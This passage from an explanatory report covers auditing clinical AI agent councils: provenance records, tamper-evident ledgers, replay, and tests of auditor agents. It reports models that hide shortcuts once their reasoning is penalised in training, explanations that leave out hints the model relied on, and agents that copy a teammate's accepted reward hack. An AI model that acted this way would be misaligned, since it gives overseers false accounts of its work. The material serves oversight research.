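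Hospitals already have a common format for part of this in HL7 FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records. Ye and colleagues describe health systems that convert their records to FHIR and attach machine-readable provenance. In FHIR, a Provenance record describes how a piece of clinical data came about, including the person, organisation or device responsible and the sources they used. An AuditEvent record describes an event in the computer system, such as someone opening a chart, and whether it succeeded. For the bleeding patient, a Provenance record would link the recommendation to the endoscopy report and the medication list, and an AuditEvent record would cover the pharmacy agent's refused order.

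Neither type has a dedicated field for an agent's prompt version or a council's votes. The hospital would have to extend the format or link the record to a separate file, and two hospitals might do that differently. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists a unified format for agent records among the field's open problems.

### Protecting the record and the patient

*ClinGuard* keeps its decision records in a tamper-evident ledger, a log that reveals later changes. Such ledgers usually rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text. Changing a single character of the text produces a different fingerprint. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later edited entry 7 to claim that the verifier had searched the whole chart, its new fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in entry 8. A person with full control of the ledger could recompute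 every fingerprint from that point on, so the hospital should regularly send the latest one to an outside body that keeps its own copy.

The ledger protects an entry only after the software has written it. If the entry was false from the start, it stays false in the ledger. The ledger also has no record of events the software never logged, so an auditor needs a second source to find them. For example, the laboratory system keeps its own log of requests for blood results, and the council's requests in that log should match the council's record.

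Different readers need different parts of the record. The ward team needs the recommendation, the sources and any objections. Someone investigating an incident needs the whole record, while a vendor fixing a software fault can usually work without the patient's name. The system should log each time someone opens the record, as most hospitals do when someone opens a chart.

How long to keep the record depends on how late questions can arise. A stroke might follow within weeks and a lawsuit years later. The law also sets minimum periods for some of these records. All parts of the record need to be kept for the same length of time. If the hospital keeps the recommendation for ten years but deletes the prompts after six months, for most of that time nobody can examine how the council reached it.

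If five agents each receive the case summary, full logging stores five copies of it, and more whenever one agent quotes it to another. It is safer to store the summary once, encrypted and under the same access rules as the chart, and to put only a reference and a fingerprint in the ledger. The hospital can then delete patient data when it has to without breaking the chain of fingerprints. After a deletion, an auditor can still prove that the text existed but can't read it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists privacy-aware auditing as another unsolved problem.

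### Why a written rationale can omit the real reason

The way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that its explanation will include what determined its choice. The cardiology agent might pick day seven because that number came up most often in its training texts about bleeding ulcers. It could then write a sensible and accurate paragraph about the patient's age, her heart rhythm and the clip on her ulcer, even though none of these affected its choice.

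Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This order allows the reasoning to affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised this problem for models in general. In medicine, Sim and Chen's *Critique of impure reason* (2025) found remarkably few studies of how models reason, as opposed to how often they are right.

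Several teams have since run tests, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. The basic method is to change something in the question and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Each model answered a question and explained its steps. The researchers then blacked out the part of the question behind each step, one step at a time, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

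Their second test is closer to what happens in a council. They added a hint to each question stating which option was correct, and in one version the hint was wrong. ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option suggested by the hint in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, although the three had answered 86–92% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Following a hint can be reasonable, because a user who states the answer may well know it, but the explanations that left it out presented a borrowed answer as the result of medical reasoning. Not every irrelevant cue had this effect, as the models hardly favoured position B after seeing example questions whose correct answer was always there.

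An agent in a council reads the other agents' answers, which can work like those hints. Whatever rationale it gives, the stored messages at least prove that it had read those answers before it gave its own.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. When they removed these concepts from the question one at a time, the answer changed for only 23.3% of them. In one question about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini gave the mother's substance use as a reason, but its answer stayed the same when that detail was removed.

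That figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. If two clues each point to the right diagnosis, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged even when the model used both. Removing a concept changed the answer 39.8% of the time when the original answer was wrong and 21.2% of the time when it was right. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that right answers can come from shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that models are less certain on questions they get wrong, and a model nearly evenly split between two options will switch after almost any edit. Their advice holds either way. They suggest treating an explanation as a hypothesis about the model's reasoning and checking whether the symptoms it mentions determine the answer, because removing symptoms had less effect than removing any other kind of concept.

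A third study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models' reasoning reflects changes to a medical question. The researchers edited questions by swapping "mild" for "severe", reversing a negation or altering the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of these edits, the new reasoning didn't mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same. When "acute mountain sickness" became "chronic", for instance, Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they checked, so the problem lies in the reasoning, which describes a patient other than the one in the question. The researchers also corrupted the written reasoning and had the models continue from it, and accuracy barely changed.

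The 72.9% comes from 11 small open models, whose individual rates ranged from 26% to 96%. These models are much weaker than those a hospital would choose in late 2026. The researchers couldn't obtain the reasoning of the commercial models in the study, so a council built on such models might be able to store only a summary written for the user.

All of these tests use questions that a good model can often answer from memory, so it needs little written reasoning. Decisions that take many steps may depend more on written reasoning. In Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a concept changed the answer more often on hard questions than on easy ones. However, only 23 of the 150 questions counted as hard, and unstable answers could also explain the result.

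### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here is a way to score points without doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model. They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have mistaken the change for success. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. When Google hid the reasoning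 from the training process in a comparable run, the model discussed shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa use these results to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

If a hospital marks down every rationale that mentions departing from a guideline, and the vendor uses those marks to train the next version of the agents, the agents might keep departing from guidelines but stop mentioning it. Nobody has tested this with a clinical council, but the risk is a good reason to keep auditors' judgements of the rationales out of training, and to measure departures by comparing the agents' orders with the guidelines.

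### Decision2Care: recorded options instead of reasons

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that works up emergency patients. It avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations by writing no text about its decisions. It uses a single decision model, not a council, to answer questions that have named options. A separate program, the controller, acts on the answers.

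The model receives the clinical state, which is all the information the system has gathered about the patient so far. It then answers questions that are either multiple-choice, such as which next step to take or which diagnosis to choose, or yes-or-no, such as whether to order a particular blood test. For each question, the model returns a probability for every option. The controller then follows fixed rules. It carries out the most probable next step, and it orders a test if the probability for that test is at least 0.5. The result is added to the clinical state and the process repeats until the most probable next step is to give the final diagnosis. The log records each question, the clinical state at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule the controller applied.

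One patient had abdominal pain soon after surgeons removed her gallbladder. From her history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, which she no longer had, and 0.05 to a clot in the lungs, the correct diagnosis. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a scan of her abdomen and to 0.96 after a scan of her chest. From these probabilities, a reviewer can see the early mistake and the result that corrected it, both of which a final explanation could omit.

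The same kind of log covers treatment. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the system first selected a combination that included ceftriaxone, a related drug. Its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then a second related drug before passing a third choice. The log includes both rejected regimens.

Bao and colleagues tested the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly. MIRA-v2, an agent that works in ordinary text, scored 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% with three different language models. The easily audited system was less accurate than the best text-based agents, mainly because it often recorded only gallstones when the patient also had an inflamed gallbladder. But it took 2.2 seconds per patient instead of more than 90, and all 546 work-ups cost $1.31, so a reviewer can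 afford to rerun a case many times.

### Taking one result away

The reruns are the most useful part of the study for an auditor. The researchers removed one source of information from each patient's final chart and had the model make the diagnosis again. Without the CT reports, accuracy among the patients who had them fell by 24.4 percentage points. Without the ultrasound reports, it fell by 16.4 points. In patients with pancreatitis, removing lipase and amylase, the blood tests used to diagnose it, lowered accuracy by 54.1 points. Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed overall accuracy by 1.3 points or less. So the diagnoses depended largely on the tests that guidelines recommend. As with the exam questions, though, a small change doesn't prove that the model made no use of the removed information, because another result may have provided the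 same information.

When the decisive results were replaced with normal ones, accuracy fell to 22.2%, as it should when the evidence points the wrong way. The system was confident enough not to request a clinician's review for only 4.2% of patients, down from about half. Even so, about one in six of these confident diagnoses was wrong.

On the full records, the system was confident about 269 patients and wrong about four of them. In all four, its confidence had jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 after a single imaging report. When the researchers removed that report, the system diagnosed three of the four correctly. The other patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system had never ordered the blood tests for pancreatitis. When they added the lipase result from the record, the diagnosis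 stayed wrong but the confidence dropped to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

One of the four may not have been a real error. The scan showed bleeding after the patient's gallbladder operation, and the system diagnosed the bleeding. The hospital's records listed the diagnosis as the inflamed gallbladder that had led to the operation, and the study counted that as the right answer. Without the step-by-step log, this case would look just like the other three.

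In a separate test on predicting which patients would die, the researchers looked for information that the system had missed. Three intensive care doctors each reviewed 72 cases and marked the records they considered essential. The system had read about half of the available records but 92.8% of the essential ones. In 91% of their reviews, the doctors found that it had read every essential record. This check would be the most valuable one for the bleeding patient, because a doctor asked to list the essential documents might well name the admission note.

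A clinical council could use this design for its main decision, when to restart apixaban, with options such as day three, day seven, day fourteen and not at all. Each specialist would give a probability for every option alongside its written opinion. The council wouldn't need a special kind of model for this. In one of the alternatives they tried, Bao and colleagues read the probability of each option directly from a general language model, which reached 87.2% accuracy. An auditor could then add the nurse's line about ibuprofen to the case summary and see whether the probabilities shift towards a later date.

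Even then, the model can score only the options on the list, so if nobody includes "find out what else she takes first", no agent can choose it. A rerun also tests only what an auditor thinks to add or remove, so someone has to find the nurse's note first. Probabilities show which option the model scored highest and reruns show which information it depended on, but neither shows how the model got from that information to that option. Bao and colleagues tested their system only on past cases, using radiologists' reports rather than the scans, and they haven't shown that clinicians who see the log make better decisions.

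### Running a decision again

An exact replay runs the same council on the same inputs and gets the same output, word for word. For this, the hospital needs much more than the saved case summary. It needs the chart as it stood when the council first ran, before later results and corrections. It also needs every agent's full instructions, the description of each tool, the order in which messages arrived and the version of the software that passed them on. The replay must use the recorded tool results, because a live search of the guidelines may return a newer edition. It must also use the same model with the same settings, including the starting number, or seed, for the random choices.

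Even that may not be enough, because many vendors don't let customers control every setting. A model's calculations can also vary slightly with the other requests the vendor's computers are processing, because the computers then do the arithmetic in a different order and round it differently. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

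In a council, these variations add up. Suppose it makes nine model calls, and each independently has a 95% chance of giving the same answer as before. The chance that all nine match is 0.95^9, or about 63%, so more than a third of replays would differ somewhere even though nobody had changed anything. An auditor will therefore usually learn more by rerunning one step from its stored inputs than by replaying the whole council. Decision2Care's log lets a reviewer ask any question again with the clinical state from when it was first asked.

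One rerun proves little when answers vary, so the auditor first has to repeat the step unchanged to see how much the answer varies by itself. Suppose the cardiology agent picks day seven in 18 of 20 unchanged reruns, but in only 4 of 20 once the summary mentions ibuprofen. Then the missing line clearly matters. If the agent still picks day seven in 17 of 20 reruns with ibuprofen included, the difference could easily be chance. That result is more worrying, because the agent may not take ibuprofen into account even when the summary mentions it. Twenty reruns are still a small sample. Even if all 20 agree, the true chance of a different answer could be as high as 14%.

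A system's average accuracy can stay stable even when a patient's diagnosis changes from one run to the next. Decision2Care's accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 87.0% over five runs, and reordering the options or rewording the questions changed it by about two points at most. An auditor looking into one decision still needs repeated runs of that patient's case.

Model updates are a bigger obstacle. Once a vendor withdraws the release that the council used, nobody can replay the decision, and a rerun on the new release shows only what the new one would do. The hospital could require the vendor by contract to keep old releases available, or it could use models it can download and store. Bao and colleagues ran two alternative decision models on a single small computer, so keeping an old version of a system that size need not be expensive. But if the council has five agents running on a large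 commercial model, the hospital has to agree with the vendor how long each release will remain available before using the council for its first patient.

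## Auditing the discussion for false agreement

A good audit record lets an outsider read a council's whole discussion, but someone still has to judge whether the agents checked anything. A clinician could do that for one patient in a few minutes. Doing it for every patient would soon become a full-time job, so researchers have started giving the work to auditor agents.

### Ten ways a discussion can fail

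*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedAgentAudit, a method built around such an agent, and applies it to six published council designs. Two are the early systems MedAgents and MDAgents. In ColaCare, a chair drafts a conclusion and the specialists accept or reject it until they agree. In MAC, general medical agents debate until a supervisor agent finds a consensus. In HealthcareAgent, supervisors check a single analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. ReConcile has no chair, so its agents read one another's answers and then vote, with confident votes counting for more.

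Each of the six designs answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets contain written questions from licensing exams, harder specialist exams and research abstracts. The other three contain questions about X-rays, scans and microscope slides. The team ran each design with four language models for text and four for images, and all the agents in a council used the same model. This made 14,400 cases in total.

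The team collected 3,600 logs of council discussions to decide what to look for. GPT-5.2 described the faults in 720 of them, and two clinical experts sorted its descriptions into ten categories of failure. Two experts then read another 360 logs and found no faults outside these categories, but they had the list while they read, which makes it easy to fit a fault into an existing category.

The auditor agent, which runs on Gemini 3 Flash, read each discussion at fixed points as it unfolded. At each point it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each failure that could occur there, without affecting the council. For each failure, the table shows the share of checked cases in which the auditor found it. The last column comes from a separate test in which clinical experts reviewed 20 of the auditor's positive verdicts on each failure.

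| Failure | Cases affected | Verdicts experts confirmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent describes something that is not in the case | 16.63% | 13 |
| An agent ignores the image or the question | 4.59% | 17 |
| The council recruits the wrong specialist | 22.71% | 19 |
| A specialist offers only general knowledge | 42.73% | 12 |
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% | 17 |
| Agents leave conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
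| A wrong majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 |
| The chair trusts a role instead of checking the case (authority bias) | 28.76% | 13 |
| The chair overlooks contradictory reasons for one answer | 5.48% | 17 |
| The chair reverses itself without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |

The 98.42% figure overstates the problem, because a case counts if one agent repeats itself once or endorses a correct answer without adding anything. Three of the four text models were right on at least 93% of the licensing questions when working alone, so there was often nothing to add. Still, the figure shows that a second agent rarely re-examines the evidence before agreeing.

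The 5.11% figure has the opposite problem, because its denominator includes many cases with no correct minority view to suppress. It would be more useful to know how often a correct minority loses when there is one. The consultation study described earlier, in which lone correct agents usually gave way, suggests that this happens often.

The discussion had little effect on accuracy. Across all questions, the models answered 73.7% correctly when working alone, and the six council designs scored between 70.2% and 74.3%. On the research abstracts, GPT-5.2 scored 77% alone and did worse in all six councils.

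### Three specialists and one wrong premise

One exam question asks which enzyme an infant lacks. The infant was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures, jaundice and an enlarged liver and spleen after starting baby foods. In a MedAgents council running on Qwen-3, a small open model, the paediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents all answered galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk. They all gave the same reason, that baby foods introduce lactose.

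The chair wrote that the three specialists agreed, added that neonatology "further supports this", and called the lactose in baby foods the critical trigger. But milk contains lactose, so a child with galactosaemia would normally fall ill within days of the first feeds. Baby foods add fructose, and the correct answer was hereditary fructose intolerance. Counting the votes would have shown perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues class the case as authority bias, because the chair accepted the explanation on the basis of three job titles and never compared it with the infant's history.

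When agents do disagree, a chair can err by siding with the majority or by deferring to the specialist. In a case about a brain scan, a radiology agent correctly reported that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. The cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The chair acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but sided with the majority. In a case about a pelvic scan, another chair followed the radiology agent against two other agents. Neither chair looked at the scan again to settle the disagreement.

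Failures like these became more common in later rounds. The table gives the share of the chair's syntheses in which the auditor found each kind of failure.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority bias | 35.30% | 63.23% | 68.75% |
| Overlooked contradictions | 3.39% | 53.23% | 69.79% |
| Suppressed correct minority | 3.75% | 17.42% | 18.75% |
| Number of syntheses audited | 4,802 | 310 | 96 |

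These councils stop once the agents agree, so only the cases they found hardest to settle reached a second or third round. Those cases would probably have produced more failures in round one as well, so the failures in later rounds don't show that longer discussions make councils worse. A fair comparison would follow the same 310 cases from one round to the next. Whatever the cause, a recommendation that took three rounds deserves more suspicion than one that took a single round.

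### Measuring whether agents share their reasons

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, use a calculation instead of an auditor agent's judgement. Their measure, Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), tests whether agents that chose the same answer also gave compatible reasons. In their example, three agents recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another says it blocks a different receptor, and the third says it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second is right about how atropine works, but a vote counts all three answers as correct.

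CARA covers only the agents that voted for the winning answer, and it needs at least two. Software splits each agent's explanation into steps and compares every step of agent A with every step of agent B. A separate language model estimates the probability that two steps contradict each other. If the probability is above 0.7, the pair scores −1. Otherwise, its score is the cosine similarity of the two steps, which is close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. The scores form a grid M, in which M(k, l) is the score for A's step k and B's step l.

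Each step then keeps only its best match in the other explanation:

- Best match for A's step k = the largest M(k, l) over all of B's steps l
- Best match for B's step l = the largest M(k, l) over all of A's steps k
- CARA(A, B) = ½ × (average best match of A's steps + average best match of B's steps)

The score for a question is the average over all pairs of agreeing agents. It can range from −1 to 1, so Wang and Yang rescale it to between 0 and 1 with the formula (score + 1) / 2.

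Suppose the cardiology and pharmacy agents both recommend day seven for the bleeding patient, and each gives two steps. Their first steps are almost the same and state that she has a high risk of stroke. In their second steps, the cardiology agent states that her kidneys clear apixaban normally, while the pharmacy agent states that they clear it slowly. If the rows of the grid are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.2, −1), the best matches along the rows are 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55, and the best matches down the columns are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The score is the mean of these two averages, 0.575, or 0.7875 after rescaling.

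The result doesn't show that the two agents disagree about how fast she clears the drug, which affects her dose. Each of the conflicting steps had a better match elsewhere, so the −1 for their contradiction was not included in any average.

Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate, the share of best matches that equal −1. In this example it is zero out of four. By the formula, a step counts as contradicted only if it conflicts with every step in the other agent's explanation, so the rate can miss many real contradictions.

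### Before and after debate

Wang and Yang tested three agents, all running on the open model Qwen 2.5 72B, on 500 licensing questions from MedQA and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which offers up to ten options per question. Each agent answered alone, read the others' answers and answered again. The table also includes the Grounded Debate Protocol, a stricter set of instructions that Wang and Yang wrote for the same agents.

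| Debate and dataset | Contradiction rate, before → after | Similarity of reasoning, before → after | CARA (rescaled), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MedQA | 0.104 → 0.035 | 0.801 → 0.787 | 0.895 → 0.892 |
| Ordinary, MedThink-Bench | 0.144 → 0.054 | 0.801 → 0.769 | 0.896 → 0.881 |
| Grounded, MedQA | 0.117 → 0.098 | 0.835 → 0.912 | 0.912 → 0.952 |
| Grounded, MedThink-Bench | 0.137 → 0.127 | 0.836 → 0.914 | 0.912 → 0.953 |

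After ordinary debate, the agents contradicted one another much less, but their reasoning became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They think agents delete the statements others object to without adopting shared reasons in their place. An agent may also adopt an answer without giving any reasons.

The drop in contradictions is the weaker half of this finding because the calculation excludes questions on which no answer had a usable majority. The share of these questions rose from 0.4% before debate to 15.2% after it on MedQA, and from 5.6% to 14.2% on MedThink-Bench. They are probably the hard ones. If each counted as a complete contradiction, there would be more contradictions after debate than in a group of agents that never conferred.

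More convincing evidence comes from MedThink-Bench, which includes the reasoning steps that clinical experts consider necessary for each question. Agents that answered independently covered 88.8% of these steps, while agents that had debated covered 80.2%. Debate therefore removed some sound reasoning along with the contradictions.

### Making agents state their grounds

Under the Grounded Debate Protocol, an agent writes each step of its reasoning as a claim and a ground. The claim is a single statement that could be false, and the ground is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. In the debate round, the agent must agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by other agents, and must give a ground for any disagreement. It may change its answer only if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning or encounters a better ground.

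Wang and Yang show the difference with a patient whose fasting blood sugar is high on two tests. In the ordinary debate, one agent picks metformin and agrees with its colleague's reasoning, while the colleague cites the first agent's analysis. Neither gives a medical reason. Under the protocol, the agents cite the diagnostic threshold for diabetes and the guideline that recommends metformin first.

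The protocol raised CARA scores by 1.43 standard deviations over ordinary debate on MedQA and by 1.62 on MedThink-Bench. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the gain on 100 MedThink-Bench questions was 1.99. The protocol needs no extra calls to the model and lengthens the output by about 9%. Removing the fixed labels from the text before scoring reduced the gain by 6–10%, so the labels explain only a small part of it.

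Compared with independent voting, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on both datasets with Qwen and by 6 points with Llama. None of these differences is statistically significant, but all three are decreases. The protocol also recovered only part of the lost expert reasoning, with coverage of 85.6%.

It is also unclear whether a council should aim for a high CARA score. Agents that have to respond to one another's claims will repeat one another's words, and that alone makes their reasoning look more similar. Wang and Yang list "complementary reasoning", in which agents reach the same answer by different and compatible routes, as a severe failure, but a council of specialists exists to produce this kind of reasoning. The cardiology agent should support day seven because of the patient's stroke risk, and the gastroenterology agent because of the state of her ulcer. If every agent quoted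 the same incomplete medication list, their CARA score would rise.

The score is also poor at distinguishing good discussions from bad ones. Pairs of agents that chose different answers still scored 0.83–0.95, because medical explanations share so much vocabulary. Three medically trained people rated 50 pairs of agreeing agents, and their ratings correlated only weakly with CARA (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

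The protocol may help auditors mainly by exposing disagreements. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the lowest CARA scores under each method. They found contradictory premises in two MedQA cases and one MedThink-Bench case after ordinary debate, compared with 12 MedQA cases and 15 MedThink-Bench cases under the protocol. An auditor can test a claim with a named ground more easily than a vague paragraph.

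### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li question whether agents need to talk at all. They argue that the gains credited to debate come from the vote at the end. They model debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, individual agents change their minds, but on average as many move away from the right answer as towards it.

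A simplified version shows why. Suppose two of three agents have answered correctly, and each agent then picks one of the three answers at random. Each agent is now right with probability 2/3, so the expected number of correct agents is still two. But a majority vote, which was certain to be right before the discussion, is now right only 20 times in 27. If only one agent had started out right, the vote would have been certain to be wrong before the discussion and right 7 times in 27 after it.

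Discussion of this kind passes right answers between agents but doesn't produce new ones. For the three agents in the earlier vote calculation, each right 80% of the time, it would lower the vote's accuracy from 89.6% to about 82%. If the agents all adopted the majority answer instead, the result of the vote would be the same as without the discussion.

Experiments on multiple-choice questions mostly support the critics. In *Debate or Vote*, agents running on a small Qwen model answered 80.2% of professional medicine questions correctly in both the first and fifth rounds. On formal logic, their accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is worse than the theory predicts. On MedQA, Wang and Yang found accuracies of 84.2% after ordinary debate and 83.8% for independent voting. The two methods had the same accuracy on MedThink-Bench. CAMP's elaborate panels also barely beat a plain vote.

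The best evidence that discussion helps comes from the council of five GPT-4 copies, where discussion beat a vote on the first answers by three percentage points. It may have helped because the facilitator pointed the agents to exactly where they disagreed, instead of asking every agent to read everything and answer again.

Defenders of debate can also point out that the fair-game argument holds only if right arguments are no more persuasive than wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which an argument won on its merits. The question was whether working in a helicopter makes it harder to place a breathing tube. An agent first answered no, because the study had found no significant difference in success. On review, the agent noted that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the gullet, and that speed matters as well as success. It changed its answer to yes, which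 was correct.

New information would make a bigger difference. In most of these experiments, all the agents read the same short question, so none has information the others lack. If the pharmacy agent on the bleeding patient's council had opened the nurse's note, it could have told the others about the ibuprofen, giving them a good reason to change their minds. A vote would have counted the pharmacy agent's answer without sharing the reason for it.

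Voting also works only when agents' answers can match. Three agents can vote for day seven, but if each writes a plan with a date, a dose, a stomach-protecting drug and a repeat blood test, the plans may differ in every part, and somebody has to combine them. So the critics have the better case on exam questions, and a hospital buying a council for such narrow choices could save money by having the agents vote instead of discuss. The case for discussion is stronger when agents hold different evidence or have to write a plan, and exam questions don't test either situation.

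### How faults spread between agents

An agent's mistake can do more damage in a council than it would alone, because the other agents may build on it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, a council had to decide whether a photograph showed a particular part of the skull. One agent correctly answered yes but mistook a white specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation. Nobody corrected this, later discussion relied on it, and the council unanimously settled on the wrong answer.

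Agents can pick up bad habits from one another as well as false facts. Vaid (November 2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied agents that rarely cheated when working alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of them cheated too, and rejecting the cheat gave little protection. The experiments were not medical, but if one agent in a clinical council claims to have reviewed a chart it never opened, and the verifier accepts the claim, the other agents may start doing the same.

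Some designs go further and reward agreement directly. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer council of seven agents that rank seven treatment options. The software uses Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the rankings match. If W is 0.7 or less, the software tells the agents furthest from the group to reconsider, for up to three rounds. Han and colleagues report an average W of 0.823 and present it as a strength.

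The weighting is more worrying. The software multiplies each agent's preferences by 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n)), where n is the number of concerns the agent has written down. An agent with no concerns keeps its full weight, while one concern reduces the weight to 59% and three reduce it to 42%. On the bleeding patient's council, an agent that recorded a possible problem with ibuprofen would lose two-fifths of its influence. An auditor should therefore read a council's rules for combining answers before its discussions, since high agreement under rules like these is partly a product of the rules.

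### How far to trust the auditor agent

To test the auditor in MedAgentAudit, Zhu and colleagues selected 20 positive and 20 negative verdicts for each of the ten failures. Three clinical experts judged each of the 400 instances without seeing the auditor's verdict, and their majority view counted as the truth. The auditor's sensitivity, the share of real failures it caught, averaged 0.965. Its specificity, the share of sound steps it passed, averaged 0.808. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.845 out of 1.

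The experts rejected 48 of the 200 positive verdicts, so about one in four was false. For authority bias, the false share was 7 in 20. If that rate holds across the whole study, the true rate of authority bias is closer to 19% of cases than 28.76%. The auditor still seems accurate enough to choose discussions for a person to read, but not to judge them on its own.

The high sensitivity is less reassuring than it looks because of how the team drew the sample. For example, the auditor reported suppressed minorities in about 5% of the steps where it looked for them. In 1,000 such steps, it would flag about 50, about 35 of them correctly, and pass the other 950. The experts checked only 20 passed steps for this failure and found no misses. But if the auditor missed a suppressed minority in one of every 20 steps it passed, a sample of 20 would still contain no misses 36% of the time. At that rate,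 it would miss about 48 real failures while catching 35, a sensitivity of about 42%.

The same sampling makes the specificity look too low. In this example, about 15 of the more than 900 sound steps would trigger a false alarm, far fewer than the one in five that a specificity of 0.808 implies. To measure what the auditor misses, experts would have to read a large random sample of the steps it passed.

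The experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.631 across all the failures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.41–0.50 for suppressed minorities, authority bias and overlooked contradictions, which are among the failures that matter most for false consensus. Nobody can measure an auditor precisely against a standard that experts apply so differently.

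The auditor may also share blind spots with the agents it audits, because it runs on Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models in the councils. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6V each answered 81–83% of the image questions correctly. But the auditor found invented details in 3.6% of the first-round analyses by Gemini agents, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.2 and 21.9% for GLM-4.6V.

Gemini may describe images more carefully, or an auditor running on the same model may hallucinate the same details. The auditor doesn't favour Gemini in general, since it reported more authority bias in Gemini's councils than in GPT-5.2's on these questions. A hospital could reduce the risk of shared errors by choosing an auditor from a different developer and having a second auditor recheck a sample.

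Auditing would also be harder with hospital charts than with exam questions. Each benchmark question has one right answer and fits into a paragraph or an image, so the auditor could compare every claim with the complete case. In a hospital, an auditor that received only the intake summary would find nothing wrong with the bleeding patient's council, because the summary supports everything the agents wrote. The auditor needs the full chart, including the documents that intake left out.

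A hospital also has no answer key, so the auditor can't know which minorities are correct. Software can use the stored votes to find every overruled minority, and a clinician can then decide whether any of them raised a valid point.

### What the clinician should see

A polished recommendation can hide all of these problems, so the doctor needs a short account of the discussion next to it. Zhu and colleagues want even unanimous recommendations to come with the evidence, the votes, the dissenting reasons, the changes between rounds and the contradictions that remain. Suppose the pharmacy agent had read the nurse's note about ibuprofen but had then given way to the others. The doctor might see this:

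- Votes: three for day seven. Before discussion, two for day seven and one for delaying the decision.
- Dissent: the pharmacy agent wanted someone to ask the patient about ibuprofen first, citing the nurse's admission note.
- Changes between rounds: the pharmacy agent switched to day seven in round two without citing new evidence.
- Unresolved contradiction: the medication list contains no ibuprofen, but the admission note does.

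The doctor could settle the matter with one question at the bedside. If the account gave only the final vote, she would have no reason to ask. The display should also quote the dissenting agent directly, since a chair that has already dismissed an objection may summarise it badly.

Changes between rounds matter even when nobody dissents at the end. In one ColaCare case, the question was whether complications of cancer surgery rise when new trainees start in July. The chair moved from "yes" to "maybe" on the same findings, and the correct answer was "no". A doctor who saw only the final "maybe" would not have known how unstable it was.

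In the actual case, however, no agent read the nurse's admission note. The display would show three votes for day seven with no dissent, changes or contradictions, and a sound decision would look the same. The doctor therefore needs one more line describing the evidence behind the votes: all three relied on the same medication list, and no agent opened the note.

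## Where clinicians approve, take over or step back

An account of the council's votes and dissents is useful to a doctor only if she sees the case in time and has the authority to change the decision. Hospitals can set up oversight in several ways, from requiring a doctor to sign every order to having one occasionally review finished cases. The right choice depends on what the council may do by itself.

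### Levels of autonomy

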